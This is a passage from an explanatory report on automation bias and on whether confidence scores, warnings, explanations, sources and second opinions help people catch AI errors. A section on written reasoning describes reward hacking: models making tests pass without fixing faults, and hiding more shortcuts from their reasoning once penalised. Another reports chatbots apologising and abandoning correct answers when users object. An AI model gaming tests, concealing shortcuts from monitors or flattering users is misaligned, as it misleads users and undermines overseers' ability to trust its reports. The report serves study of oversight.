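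People who don't know an answer can also decline to give one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people do this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, chosen because the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. Participants could leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

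When no money was at stake, participants declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the time without AI, depending on the experiment, and between 1% and 6% of the time with it. With AI, they answered more questions but got fewer right (9.2%, compared with 27.5% without it). In the experiment that measured confidence, it rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. If people had used the AI only where they had no idea of the answer, they wouldn't have lost so many correct answers.

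In most of these experiments, participants had to ask for the advice. The result was nearly the same when the advice appeared automatically, with the share of declined answers falling from 35% to 1%. Search engines and writing assistants often show AI answers without a request, so people may see one before considering whether they know enough to answer.

This is a particular problem for undercutting defeaters, which may leave a user with no good reason for any answer. A user who no longer thinks of "I don't know" as an option may notice the defeater and still repeat the AI's answer.

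The film experiments can't show how well people tell good advice from bad, because the advice was nearly always wrong. Neither set of experiments tested whether making people answer before seeing the advice would have helped. Both fit the idea that people go wrong because they haven't formed a judgment beforehand, but they don't isolate that cause.

### Contrary evidence that people don't look at

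Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people follow a system without consulting evidence that contradicts it, from strong automation bias, in which they know about that evidence and follow the system anyway. The crew member on the Vincennes who missed Flight 655 in the log had at least tried to check, which people showing weak automation bias do not do.

The usual explanation is that people save mental effort by relying on the automated prompt instead of looking for themselves. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that people who believed computers make better decisions were only slightly more likely to follow wrong prompts. In their earlier work, where participants could easily see all the relevant information, this belief had strongly predicted whether people followed the computer. They concluded that effort and attention matter more when the evidence is hard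 to get. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, similarly reports that users defer more as an output becomes harder to check.

Researchers often can't tell which form of bias an experiment has found. A pilot who shuts down the wrong engine may not have looked at the instruments, or may have looked and believed the checklist instead. To find out which, researchers need to record what people looked at, for instance by tracking their eyes or making them click to reveal each instrument.

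Jovchevski and colleagues also think that an error may not count as automation bias if the operator had an unreasonable workload. This seems a fair judgment of the operator, but an official with thirty seconds per case will miss the same defeaters whether or not we call the error automation bias.

### Contrary evidence that people discount

During the Iraq War in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Jovchevski and colleagues report that the operators followed the system's threat classification even though they had noticed errors in some of its displays. Those errors were an undercutting defeater because they gave the operators reason to doubt the classification.

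In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) studied the same problem under controlled conditions. In their first experiment, 105 physicians decided whether to give a new drug to 60 fictitious patients. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels did not predict who would benefit. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. After each decision, the physicians saw whether the patient had recovered.

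The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups (the difference between 70% and 20%), but they gave it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to realise it.

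The AI's labels changed what evidence the physicians saw, so they may not have simply ignored it. On average, a physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the other 30. At those rates, about 19 patients in the first group would recover and 14 in the second, simply because more of the first group got the drug. The physicians also saw only about three untreated "highly sensitive" patients, too few to show how many would have recovered without the drug. Their rating of 69.5 is very close to the recovery rate with the drug, so they may have forgotten to subtract the recovery rate without it.

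Treated patients recovered at similar rates in both groups, so a physician could have found the defeater, but only by thinking to compare treated patients alone. Excessive trust doesn't fully explain the result either, because physicians who rated the AI as more reliable did not rely significantly more on its labels when deciding whom to treat.

### Fluent wording taken for accuracy

Language models write confidently whether or not they are right, so fluent wording may persuade people to accept wrong answers. NEJM Clinician introduced the Pakistani trial by asking how vulnerable physicians are to this "fluency trap". The trial shows that wrong advice does harm, but not that the wording was responsible, because both groups read fluent text from ChatGPT and the only difference was whether it contained errors.

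*Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested the effect of fluent wording directly. Marcoccia and colleagues think fluency may explain their results, but they also mention that people may trust AI or that a ready answer may feel easier to commit to. A direct test would give people the same wrong answer in confident and hesitant wording.

Automation bias doesn't require fluent text. The radiologists in the mammography study saw a suggested rating, the physicians in the drug experiment saw a label, and both groups still made mistakes. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that people read fluent text uncritically. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, most of them with GPT-4's advice. When the model's answer was wrong, the radiologists' diagnosis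 matched it between 25% and 80% of the time, depending on how the model presented it. Whether the accompanying explanation was correct made little difference. Some matches must have been coincidences, since a radiologist can make the same mistake without the model's advice.

### Time pressure and stakes

In one of Shaw and Nave's other experiments, some participants had 30 seconds for each question. In another, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. The table shows how often participants followed the assistant when they consulted it, along with d' and c calculated from those rates.

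| Condition | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| No reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| Reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.2 | −0.8 |

The values are rough because they come from group averages. Even without a time limit, people could barely tell correct advice from wrong advice, so the limit could not make them much worse at it, and its effect on how selectively they followed the advice was not statistically significant. The limit did make overrides less useful, since noticing a mistake doesn't help much without time to correct it. Among participants under time pressure who had consulted the assistant when it was wrong, 6.2% rejected its answer and found the right one, while 13.8% rejected it and still got the question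 wrong.

When the assistant's advice was correct, participants who used it regularly were right 71.3% of the time under the time limit, compared with 46.9% for participants who had no AI and no limit. An employer who sees only how much faster staff work with a good system may not notice how badly they would do when it fails.

Reward and feedback helped participants tell wrong answers from correct ones. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, up from 20.0%, and followed slightly more of the correct ones, whereas general distrust would have made them follow fewer of both. The experiment combined the money with the feedback, so it can't show which caused the improvement, and few employers could provide such immediate feedback.

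Marcoccia and colleagues tested monetary incentives without feedback. Participants gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the two experiments that reminded participants of these stakes before every question, the incentives raised the share of declined answers when AI was available from 2% to 8% in one and from 1% to 7% in the other. Without AI, people facing the same stakes declined about 40% of the time. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the incentives' effect on willingness to decline, but found no significant sign of this in any of the three experiments.

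The reward did raise the share of correct answers among people with AI, from 11% to 16% in one of these experiments and from 7% to 14% in the other. Where they had to request the advice, the reward also led them to request it less. But they still did badly. In the earlier experiment with the same payments, people with AI got 17% of the questions right and declined 2%. At ten cents a question, they would have lost about 38 cents on average over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for people without AI.

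The stakes may have helped less here than in Shaw and Nave's experiment because effort was less useful. People can work out the price of the ball by thinking carefully, but not the color of a turtle in a film they have never seen. Ten cents is also a small sum, and a doctor whose patient could die may behave differently.

### Expertise

Expertise should help people find mistakes, because experts can compare the AI's judgment with a better one of their own. If users answer a yes-or-no question independently and follow the AI only when it agrees with them, d' is twice the z-score of their accuracy. That gives a d' of 0.5 for users who are right 60% of the time, 1.7 for those who are right 80% of the time and 3.3 for those who are right 95% of the time. The mammography study fits this pattern, since very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the suggestion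 was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often.

But experts get this advantage only if they form their own judgment and use it. In a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to make errors of omission. The physicians in the drug experiment averaged 13 years of experience but made much the same mistakes as the anonymous internet users in an earlier version. Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference in d' or c between people who did well on a task without AI and people who did badly.

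In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers, while those with more trust in AI followed more. An employer might therefore learn more from testing staff on known errors than from counting their years of service. Such a test needs many errors, because with only three, as in the physician trials, a user who rejects them all has an F of 0 and an infinite d'. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* suggests combining several tests and adding half a case to each count, which would turn this F into 0.5/4, or 12.5%.

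### When people rely too little

People also reject good advice. Jovchevski and colleagues mention algorithm aversion, in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it still does better than they do. This general distrust raises c and leaves d' unchanged.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in which a language model raised a red alert when it classified something the clinician had recorded as incorrect or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinicians' decisions unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

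Clinicians don't reliably reject harmful advice either. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, evaluators found 115 responses with potentially harmful recommendations. Clinicians appeared to have fully adopted 22% of them and partly adopted 37%. The full adoption rate was slightly higher than for the mostly good advice in the red-alert trial. The two studies used different systems, so we can't calculate d' from these figures, but they offer little sign that clinicians followed good advice more often than harmful advice.

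The clinicians who received red alerts had already written down their own view, whereas people who ask a chatbot often have none. This difference may explain why some studies find too much reliance and others too little. In Berger and colleagues' study, people whose own answer conflicted with the AI's adopted its correct advice 34% of the time and its wrong advice 20% of the time. These rates give a c of about +0.6, compared with −1.1 in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, but d' is only about 0.4. Having an opinion already seems to have made people less willing to take the AI's advice without making them much better at telling when it was wrong.

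## Do explanations, confidence scores and warnings help users find errors?

Designers can show users the reasons for a recommendation, a confidence score or a warning. Such a signal can help users find errors only if it appears more often when the recommendation is wrong than when it is right. A signal that appears equally often in both cases may make users more trusting or more suspicious, but it can't help them choose which recommendations to reject.

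Suppose the 95% accurate AI from the worked example shows a warning on 60% of its wrong outputs and 10% of its right ones, and the user is right 80% of the time. The table covers 1,000 outputs.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Chance of error | Chance that the AI is right when the user disagrees | What a user who disagrees should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 95 | 30 | 24% | 44% | Override |
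| No warning | 855 | 20 | 2.3% | 91% | Follow |

Most outputs with a warning are still correct, so a user who rejected all of them would lose 95 right answers to remove 30 mistakes. But a user who already disagrees with an output should override it if it has a warning. Warnings are six times as common on wrong outputs as on right ones, and under the override rule any ratio above 4.75 is enough for this user.

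The gain is small. The user would override the AI 43 times and be right 24 times, which raises the number of correct answers from 950 to 955. The gain disappears if the cases that trigger warnings are also hard for people. If the user's accuracy on those cases drops to 60%, the AI is right in 68% of the disagreements, and the user should follow it despite the warning.

Many experiments measure only whether people's decisions became more accurate. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can mislead. If an AI system is right more often than its users, anything that makes them follow it more will raise their accuracy, even if they catch fewer of its mistakes. Separate figures for right and wrong advice show whether this has happened.

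### Feature explanations and heat maps

A feature explanation lists the facts that most influenced an output. One way to find them is to change the inputs slightly and record how the output changes, for instance by removing a job applicant's degree and seeing how far the score falls. For an image, a heat map colours the areas that most influenced the output.

A heat map can expose a mistake when it highlights the wrong thing, such as the grass in Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's example of a misclassified animal. It doesn't reveal the mistake when the system relies on the right area but misclassifies it. A map centred on a lump looks much the same whether the system has correctly called the lump harmless or missed a cancer. The map may also misrepresent how the system reached its output. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, warns that a plausible heat map neither proves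 that the explanation is faithful nor prevents over-reliance.

In 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had already found that showing people how a model reached its prediction could make them less likely to notice large errors, because they concentrated on the model's reasoning instead of the case. According to *An Exploratory Study*, Jabbour and colleagues found in 2023 that clinicians became significantly less accurate when they used AI that the researchers had deliberately biased, which is the kind of harm a good explanation would have to prevent.

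In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Those who saw a written explanation followed right advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for those who didn't. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. By these figures, explanations raised accuracy from about 62% to 65% but didn't help people catch errors. Both groups were less accurate than if they had always followed the AI, which would have given them 75%.

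The AI judged each car from its photos and its specifications, and some participants saw these two judgments separately. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two judgments agreed. Agreement was therefore no guide to whether the AI was right, but people still found it reassuring. When they could see that the judgments agreed, they overrode only 25.0% of the wrong advice, down from 37.5%, and followed more of the right advice. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong stayed about the same (d' of about 0.2), while their bias towards accepting advice grew (c went from about −0.4 to −0.8). The AI gave wrong advice on only 16 cars, eight with agreeing judgments and eight with conflicting ones, so the exact rates might differ for other cars.

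The participants never learned whether they had been right, so they couldn't discover that agreement meant nothing. But feedback may not be enough. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) told 320 people the correct answer after every decision. They predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, while others also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

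None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. Much of the increase with explanations occurred when the prediction was wrong, but this finding comes from an exploratory analysis and needs confirmation. The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people's decisions.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports another experiment, which measured the same people's accuracy after they saw a prediction and again after they saw the explanation. Their accuracy was 33.67% at both points when the prediction was wrong, and went from 64.8% to 62.0% when it was right. The sample was small, but there was no sign that the explanation helped people recover from a wrong prediction.

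Whether an explanation persuades people may depend more on their experience with AI than on whether the AI is right. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who had chosen a wrong answer saw the AI's right answer with a written explanation. Those with no experience of AI switched to the right answer 76.7% of the time, compared with 51.1% for those with experience. Written explanations seemed to convince newcomers most, whether or not the AI was right.

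Some explanations do help, usually by revealing a weakness. Mishra and colleagues describe an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation reduced people's reliance specifically on wrong answers. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations improved reliance by showing where and why the AI might fail. This fits the test, because a contradiction is probably more common in explanations of wrong answers, whereas a consistent explanation can accompany any answer.

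People don't always act on a contradiction. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports that participants were more likely to question an AI's decision when its visual and written explanations conflicted, but in the car experiment, showing people that the two judgments conflicted had no effect. Mishra and colleagues think this may be because the screen didn't explain what a conflict meant. They suggest showing the separate judgments only when these conflict, and stating how much less reliable the advice then is. That message would be true only if the system made more mistakes when its judgments conflicted, and the AI in their experiment did not.

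### Numerical confidence

An image classifier usually gives each possible answer a score, converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100, and displays the highest. This calculation doesn't guarantee that answers marked 90% are right 90% of the time. According to *AI, Take the Wheel*, modern neural networks are poorly calibrated, and their high-confidence predictions are often wrong.

Developers can adjust confidence scores to match past results, but a score helps users find errors only if it is also lower on wrong outputs than on right ones. A system that is right 95% of the time and marks every output "95%" is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't help users find the errors.

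Suppose instead that the system gives 800 of its 1,000 outputs a confidence score of 98% and the other 200 a score of 83%, and that both scores are accurate. The lower score appears on 34 of the 50 wrong outputs and 166 of the 950 right ones, so it passes the test. But a user who is right 80% of the time should still follow the AI on those 200 cases, because 83% is higher than 80%. The score also gives no warning of the other 16 errors, which the system marks 98%.

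This may explain some disappointing results. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people were more likely to accept recommendations with high confidence scores than those with low scores. But their decisions didn't improve, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence. A hospital could avoid this problem by sending such cases to a specialist instead of the usual reader.

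In 2024, however, some of the researchers from the GPT-4o experiment found that people made better decisions when they were given information about a model's uncertainty as well as its prediction than when they were given the prediction alone. *AI, Take the Wheel* also cites medical research in which doctors diagnosed more accurately with AI that displayed its confidence than with AI that didn't. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) concludes more cautiously from earlier work that confidence scores help people adjust their trust but don't by themselves improve the decisions people and AI make together.

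The same paper mentions 2022 research in which people became more accurate when the AI appeared more confident than it was. If people reject too much good advice, inflated scores will make them follow more of it. But an employer who inflates the scores also removes one of the few signs that a particular output is doubtful.

Users could learn to correct for a misleading confidence score if they found out how the AI's predictions turned out. According to *Learning to Trust* (2026), they would have to remember errors across many cases, work out how often the AI is right at each level of confidence, and change when they rely on it. A shopper who sees each result immediately might manage this, but a recruiter who never hears what became of rejected candidates could not.

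### Warnings that a case is unfamiliar

A program can detect unfamiliar cases by turning each case into a list of numbers and measuring how far it is from the cases in the training data. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the program warns the user. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp point out that this can reveal problems that an explanation would miss, even though it doesn't make the system more transparent.

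The portable scanner example from the start of the report shows how informative such a warning can be. The AI was wrong on 40 of 100 portable scans and on 10 of the other 900. A warning on every portable scan would therefore appear on 80% of the wrong outputs and about 6% of the right ones, so it would be nearly 13 times as common on wrong outputs as on right ones.

If the hospital then replaced all its scanners with portable ones, the warning would appear on every scan. Radiologists would correctly learn from it that the AI was right on only 60% of their scans, but the warning could no longer help them pick out the ones the AI got wrong. They would need a second signal or another system.

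Unfamiliar cases aren't always difficult. A new logo in the corner of every image could trigger the warning without affecting the AI's accuracy. The warning can also miss difficult cases. A rare cancer that looks like a common harmless lump may fall well within the range of the training data, in which case the radiologist would get no warning about a scan that needed one.

An AI's accuracy can depend as much on how staff collect the input as on the patient. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes a live experiment in which 20 operators used ultrasound to scan the same five patients. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, since the angle, focus and pressure of the probe all affect the image. The operators' biopsy recommendations were about as accurate after they saw the AI's advice (69.2%) as before (69.8%). With only five patients, the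 range is a rough guide, but it suggests that a warning such as "Image out of focus, scan again" could be useful, because the operator could then fix the input instead of having to decide whether to trust a doubtful output.

Case-by-case warnings raised physicians' average score in the ChatGPT-5.1 trial, but the average doesn't show whether they rejected more wrong advice, followed more correct advice, or both.

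### A language model's stated uncertainty

A chatbot generates the words "I'm not certain" just as it generates the rest of its answer. They may reflect a tendency to get that kind of question wrong, but they may also reflect training that rewarded cautious language on certain subjects. If a model hedges on every medical question, the hedges don't help users tell which of its medical answers are wrong.

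*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports that Kim and colleagues found hedging made users less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. We would expect this if hedges were no more common on wrong answers than on right ones, or if users reacted to hedging in general but didn't use it to decide which answers to check.

When a model is confidently wrong, its answer contains no hedge to warn the user, and a longer answer can make the error more convincing. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations raised people's confidence in a language model's answers without improving their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Users who take length as a sign of care are therefore relying on something that doesn't help them find errors.

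Developers can test a model's stated uncertainty by asking it thousands of questions with known answers and counting how often it hedges when it is right and when it is wrong. The result would apply only to similar questions, because a model's hedging might help users spot errors about history but not about drug doses.

### Sources the user can open

A chatbot may search for documents, use them to write its answer, and link to the pages it used. Reading those pages can help users tell whether the answer is right. If the chatbot adds a link to every answer, the presence of a link doesn't help, because wrong answers have links too.

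Suppose a system is right 95% of the time, and the linked page fails to support half of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. If a user finds that the page doesn't support an answer, the chance that the answer is wrong rises from 5% to about 34%. If the page does support it, the chance falls to 2.7%.

Those 2.7% are the silent failures. The page may be wrong, or the system may have left out a newer page that contradicts it. A reader who opens only the links in the answer will find neither problem. A reader can also easily see a familiar name and number on a page and miss that the page is about a different year or group of patients.

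*Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which an AI system's explanations pointed to relevant parts of the evidence and described how those parts affected its verdict or certainty. Unlike the general summaries in some earlier studies, these explanations did not increase people's reliance on wrong advice compared with giving no explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, adds that they didn't reduce it either.

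Almost everyone who saw no explanation mentioned using the evidence documents, which may have made the explanations less necessary. Because that group could read the documents too, the experiment can't show how much the documents helped. The participants were also crowdworkers doing a structured task, whereas a lawyer with an hour to check forty links might open only a few.

Even so, sources have an advantage over most explanations. The car explanations described how the AI had reached its advice but gave no further evidence about the car. Mishra and colleagues cite Fok and Weld's argument that transparency helps most when people can use it to verify an answer. A buyer who could open the car's repair history would have a reason, independent of the AI's reasoning, to accept or reject the price.

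### Questioning the system

Users who doubt a chatbot's answer can object to it. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, studied how models respond. They asked 14 language models 210 questions about subjects such as health, law and history, then challenged the answers with prepared objections. Some objections disputed the answer ("That's completely false"), and others disputed the model's reasoning or its right to give advice. One of the 14 models, Llama 3.3 70B, classified the resulting 32,340 replies.

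The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18.4%, dropped it in 15.1% and replaced it with a different one in 1.5%. In 85% of replies they also validated the user, for instance with praise, agreement or an apology. About a third of replies contained an explicit apology, and in 59% of those the models still kept the claim. A user who reads "I apologise" may think the model has corrected an answer that hasn't changed.

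The researchers objected whether or not the answer was right, and their objections contained no new evidence. About 96% of the original answers to the factual questions were correct. If the models dropped claims on these questions about as often as overall, most of the dropped claims must have been true. In the researchers' example, a chatbot correctly names London as the capital of the UK, then apologises and changes its answer to Edinburgh when the user calls this false.

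The wording of an objection also affected the reply. Telling a model that it wasn't qualified to give advice made it 6.7 percentage points less likely, on average, to keep its recommendation, while questioning the grounds for the recommendation made it 9.4 points more likely to keep it. Neither objection identifies a mistake in the advice. The differences between models were even larger, with GPT-5.2 dropping its claim in 0.8% of replies and a small DeepSeek model in 40%.

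When a model abandons an answer after being challenged, this is evidence of an error only if the model is more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. The study can't show whether it is, because too few of the factual answers were wrong and the researchers didn't mark the advice or explanations as right or wrong. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and, when challenged, abandons 30% of its wrong answers and 15% of its right ones. If it abandons an answer, the chance that the answer was wrong is still only 9.5%. If it keeps the answer, the chance is 4.2%, only slightly lower than the 5% before the challenge.

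A model may rarely abandon its answers when challenged, but that rarity doesn't make an abandoned answer more likely to be wrong. If the model drops 0.8% of its right answers and 0.8% of its wrong ones, a dropped answer is no more likely to be wrong than one it keeps. Insistence is also weak evidence that an answer is right if the model habitually defends its answers, because it will defend its mistakes too.

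When a chatbot agrees with a radiologist's stated opinion, it may only be repeating that opinion, as in the example of the leading question about a rash. The radiologist therefore shouldn't count the reply as a second reading.

In health advice, 57% of replies to a challenge deferred to an outside expert or source, often by recommending a doctor, compared with 49% in legal advice and about 14% in politics. The rate seems to depend on whether the subject has an obvious profession to refer people to, so a referral isn't a sign that the model has found a problem with its answer. Seeing a doctor may still be a good idea, because a doctor can examine the patient.

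A better question is one whose answer the user can check. Only 12% of the replies named specific evidence. A user could ask which clause of a contract supports an answer, or give the model a document it hasn't seen. If the model then quotes a clause that rules out its first answer, the user can read the clause instead of judging whether the apology was sincere.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before giving an answer, and this text can reveal an error that is not apparent from the answer. For example, a coding model might write that it will make a program pass its tests without fixing the fault, and then report that the program works. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking, because the model gets a good score in training without doing the intended task.

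*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that after Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was improving.

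This was a small training run that didn't contribute to any released model. In a comparable run in which the process that applied the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore probably why the model stopped mentioning shortcuts in the first run. Google cites the case to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

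Suppose a model takes a shortcut on 100 of 1,000 tasks and never mentions one that it didn't take. If it fails to mention 11.2% of its shortcuts, a task with no mention of a shortcut has a 1.2% chance of containing one. If it fails to mention 36.4%, the chance is 3.9%. An admission in the reasoning is an excellent warning in both cases, but a task without one is about three times as likely to contain a shortcut in the second. Users can't detect this difference by reading the reasoning, so they have to rely on the developer to test for it.

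Ordinary mistakes are even harder to find this way. When a model gets a drug's maximum dose wrong, it hasn't taken a shortcut that its reasoning could reveal. The wrong dose may appear early in the reasoning, followed by correct arithmetic, and a doctor will notice the error only by knowing the right dose or looking it up.

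## Who should settle a conflict between the AI and other evidence?

A doctor who looks up a drug's maximum dose may find that the AI has recommended more. The person, system or rule that settles this conflict is its arbiter. Usually the arbiter is the user, who reads the AI's advice and makes the final decision. A hospital could instead leave that decision to a colleague, a second AI system or a rule agreed in advance.

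### Lange's argument for a human arbiter

Lange expects the four conditions for withholding deference to apply sometimes. When one does, someone has to notice it and decide what to believe, and Lange gives this job to a human. Lange's argument doesn't depend on accountability or autonomy, the usual grounds for human oversight.

The argument shows that AI recommendations need an arbiter that can recognise defeaters, but that arbiter could be a machine. If a program detected unfamiliar scans more reliably than radiologists do, the same reasoning would support letting the program decide when to set the AI's output aside. The argument also doesn't support people whose overrides make decisions worse, as most of the bail judges' overrides seem to have done.

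Arguments from responsibility don't have this weakness. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, cite an account of "meaningful human control" according to which people should stay in control of important decisions and so remain morally responsible for them. This could justify keeping a human arbiter even if they lower accuracy. Suppose an AI system is right in 990 of 1,000 cases, and its overseer's overrides reduce that to 980. On Lange's argument, the overseer should lose the power to override. A defender of human control might let the overseer keep it, but would have to justify the ten extra mistakes to the people harmed by them.

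People can also take responsibility without settling each case themselves. If a hospital director chose the system, checked its record and could withdraw it, the director is responsible for its mistakes, much as they would be for those of a faulty scanner.

### Defer, overrule or ask a colleague

Pozzi and colleagues compare three proposals for doctors, using an invented case. A 75-year-old patient with kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut has a small blood clot in the lung. An AI system with a record comparable to that of human doctors recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker would give none and monitor the patient closely. Both an untreated clot and bleeding can be fatal, and clinical guidelines don't specify which treatment is better for small clots like this one.

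If Dr Parker defers, the patient gets treatment quickly. But she can see that the patient is stable, and she knows the patient fears blood thinners after a bad experience. The AI has neither piece of information, so even preemption wouldn't require her to defer. Pozzi and colleagues add that claims about AI outperforming doctors are often inflated. That objection has weakened now that systems such as MAI-DxO outperform doctors at diagnosis, but the best treatment also depends on which risks the patient would rather take.

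Laws and ethical guidelines often require that doctors be able to overrule an AI system. Pozzi and colleagues object that these rules don't specify when they should, so a doctor who dislikes algorithms may reject good advice. In their example of a harmful override, staff at the Alton Towers theme park in England overruled a rollercoaster's computerised safety system in 2015, causing a crash that seriously injured five people. The accident shows that a human veto isn't always the safe option, though not how often overrides do harm.

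Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a doctor should consult another doctor if the AI contradicts their diagnosis, but need not if it agrees. Two doctors can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they realise what evidence is missing, whereas Kempt and Nagel think an AI system can neither give such reasons nor respond to them. Their claim fits an image classifier better than a current chatbot, although a chatbot may change its answer in response to a bad reason as readily as a good one.

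Kempt and Nagel also appeal to responsibility. They imagine a doctor who consults a colleague with an excellent record. The colleague disagrees, then dies before explaining why. Kempt and Nagel say we wouldn't allow the doctor to adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. But the colleague's death doesn't make the diagnosis weaker evidence. If the colleague was right far more often than the doctor, the doctor should probably believe the diagnosis, and can take responsibility for acting on it.

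Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, reply that agreement between a doctor and an AI system also needs justifying, since the two can reach the same answer for different reasons and both be wrong. They conclude that Kempt and Nagel's rule would have to require a second opinion in every case, even when the doctor and the system agree, and that this would cancel the time AI saves.

This doesn't follow, because a second opinion has much less to correct when the doctor and the AI agree. In the worked example from the start of the report, both are wrong on only 10 of the 770 scans they agree on, but one of them is wrong every time they disagree. If the doctor instead caught only 8 of the AI's 50 mistakes, both would be wrong on 42 of the 834 scans they agreed on, or 5%. A hospital could find out how often both are wrong by sending a random sample of the scans they agree on to a second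 doctor.

Pozzi and colleagues raise two other problems with second opinions. Waiting for one could harm a patient who needs treatment soon, and the second doctor might recommend a third treatment. They reject any standard procedure and suggest that Dr Parker might learn from the disagreement, for example by choosing a shorter course of blood thinners. But a shorter course could still cause bleeding and fail to prevent another clot, so Dr Parker would need evidence that it suits this patient.

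They are more convincing when they distinguish disagreements about evidence from disagreements about values. If Dr Parker and the AI agree on the chances of a clot and of bleeding but disagree about which is worse, a more accurate arbiter wouldn't help, and the patient should decide.

### A second person who breaks ties

An AI's second opinion can't help if its disagreement with the doctor stays hidden. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) worry that doctors will look at the AI's diagnosis first and fit their own to it. One solution they mention is a system that responds only to a diagnosis the doctor has already made.

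Berger and colleagues studied a scheme they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI system each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without AI advice, and that person's answer is final.

They calculated what the scheme would have decided by pairing up unaided judgments from ten existing datasets, in which people had judged cases with and without AI advice. The data covered 3,220 cases and more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. They didn't try the scheme with real teams, and a real tiebreaker might do better or worse, for instance by taking more care after learning that a colleague and the AI disagree.

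The scheme was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The overall gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3). The evidence from individual datasets is weaker, and in four of them the interval includes zero.

The gain comes from what happens after a disagreement. The table applies the average rates to 1,000 cases.

| | Disagreements | Right answers with AI advice | Right answers with a tiebreaker |
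|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 210 | 71 (34%) | 149 (71%) |
| AI wrong | 130 | 104 (80%) | 61 (47%) |
| Total | 340 | 175 | 210 |

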